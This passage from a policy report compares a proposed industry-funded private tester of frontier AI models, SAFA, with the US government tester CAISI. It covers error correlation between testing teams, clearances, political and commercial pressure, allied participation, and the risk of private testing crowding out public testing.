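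The earlier formula can show when this would happen. Suppose that one strong team misses 20% of dangers and that splitting it creates two weaker teams that each miss 40%. If their errors are unrelated, 16% of dangers get past both teams, slightly fewer than the strong team misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 28%, well above the strong team's 20%. The split helps only when the correlation is below about 0.17. Errors may well be more correlated than that among people who have worked in the same few laboratories and read the same papers.

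A single private tester would also be faster for the developer, who would set up access once and explain the model to one team. The tester could begin with quick tests and move its best people to whatever looked worrying, without waiting for an agency to finish a different test.

A private body could also be less exposed to politics. CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its assessments, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed by Reuters. A private body could keep the same staff and publish in the same way whoever was president. A company that had fallen out with the administration, as Anthropic had, might also expect fairer treatment from a private body.

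Supporters could add that a private body would be easier for other countries to join. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. A private board could give a Korean or French official a vote on its decisions, which an American agency can't do, and the body could hire foreign researchers who would never get an American clearance. A foreign developer might also hesitate to give an unreleased model to a government whose signals intelligence agency wants to use such models.

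These are serious advantages for tests that don't need secrets. Replacement goes wrong when a test does need them, because an uncleared team can't recognise a correct weapon design, however fast or talented it is. The body would have to keep asking the agencies for help with the nuclear test, and the agencies might have nobody to send if they had closed their testing programmes.

The staffing argument is also partly wrong to assume that both organisations would recruit the same people. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory can't take classified knowledge to SAFA, and a Canadian AI researcher generally can't work on the NSA's classified test. Keeping both organisations would therefore make use of some people whom either one alone would lose. Where they did compete, for example over experts in building hacking agents, the government could borrow staff for a few months at a time or pay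 more.

A tester outside government wouldn't be free from politics either. The June export controls forced a private company to switch off its models within days of their launch. A president who disliked one of SAFA's findings could put similar pressure on the companies that pay for it. Compared with a government agency, SAFA would face somewhat less political risk but more commercial risk, because it would be closer to those companies.

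Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. They suggest reserving board seats for allied governments from the start. That would help, but foreign board members would still depend on American goodwill. An order like the June export controls could bar SAFA's foreign testers from the models they were supposed to examine. Allied governments can also build their own institutes, as Britain has done.

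Replacing government testing with private testing would be hard to reverse if it failed. Government testers with security clearances would find other jobs, and new hires could wait months for a clearance before seeing a classified question. A government that kept a small testing programme could close it later with little loss if the private body turned out to be excellent.

### How private testing could crowd out public testing

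A government can weaken its own testing without deciding to replace it with private testing. Logan Koepke's question about what role would be left for government testing reflects this worry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models without settling the government's role weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm.

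They were talking about private testing in general, but SAFA could make the problem worse in several ways. It could hire people CAISI needs, such as its adviser Paul Christiano, whom SAFA's planners were already considering. SAFA could also take up developers' time. An engineer who has spent three weeks helping one tester may give the next a slower answer or an older version of the model. A member of Congress who wants to save money could cite SAFA as a reason not to give CAISI the larger budget in the draft House bill.

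Officials might also wait for the industry to agree on standards before making their own rules, as the White House reportedly chose to do after its draft order stalled. If the companies take two years to agree, the government could go that long without deciding what its own tests are for.

So far there is little evidence that private testing has caused CAISI's troubles. CAISI received its small budget, lost its directors and stopped publishing before SAFA opened, and officials made most of those decisions for other reasons. Private testing could increase demand for public testing. Someone has to check whether SAFA's results are right, and OpenAI is asking Congress to strengthen CAISI while helping to plan SAFA. If SAFA passed a model that later caused an expensive attack, Congress would probably want a government tester more than before.

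Whether SAFA's testing complements or replaces CAISI's will depend partly on the terms SAFA sets for its members. Its charter could require a developer that submits a model to SAFA to give CAISI the same version on the same day, with the same tools and the same record of the model's reasoning. This would take the companies very little extra work, since they would already have prepared it all for SAFA. It would also stop a developer in a hurry from favouring the tester it pays. CAISI would still need enough staff to use the access.
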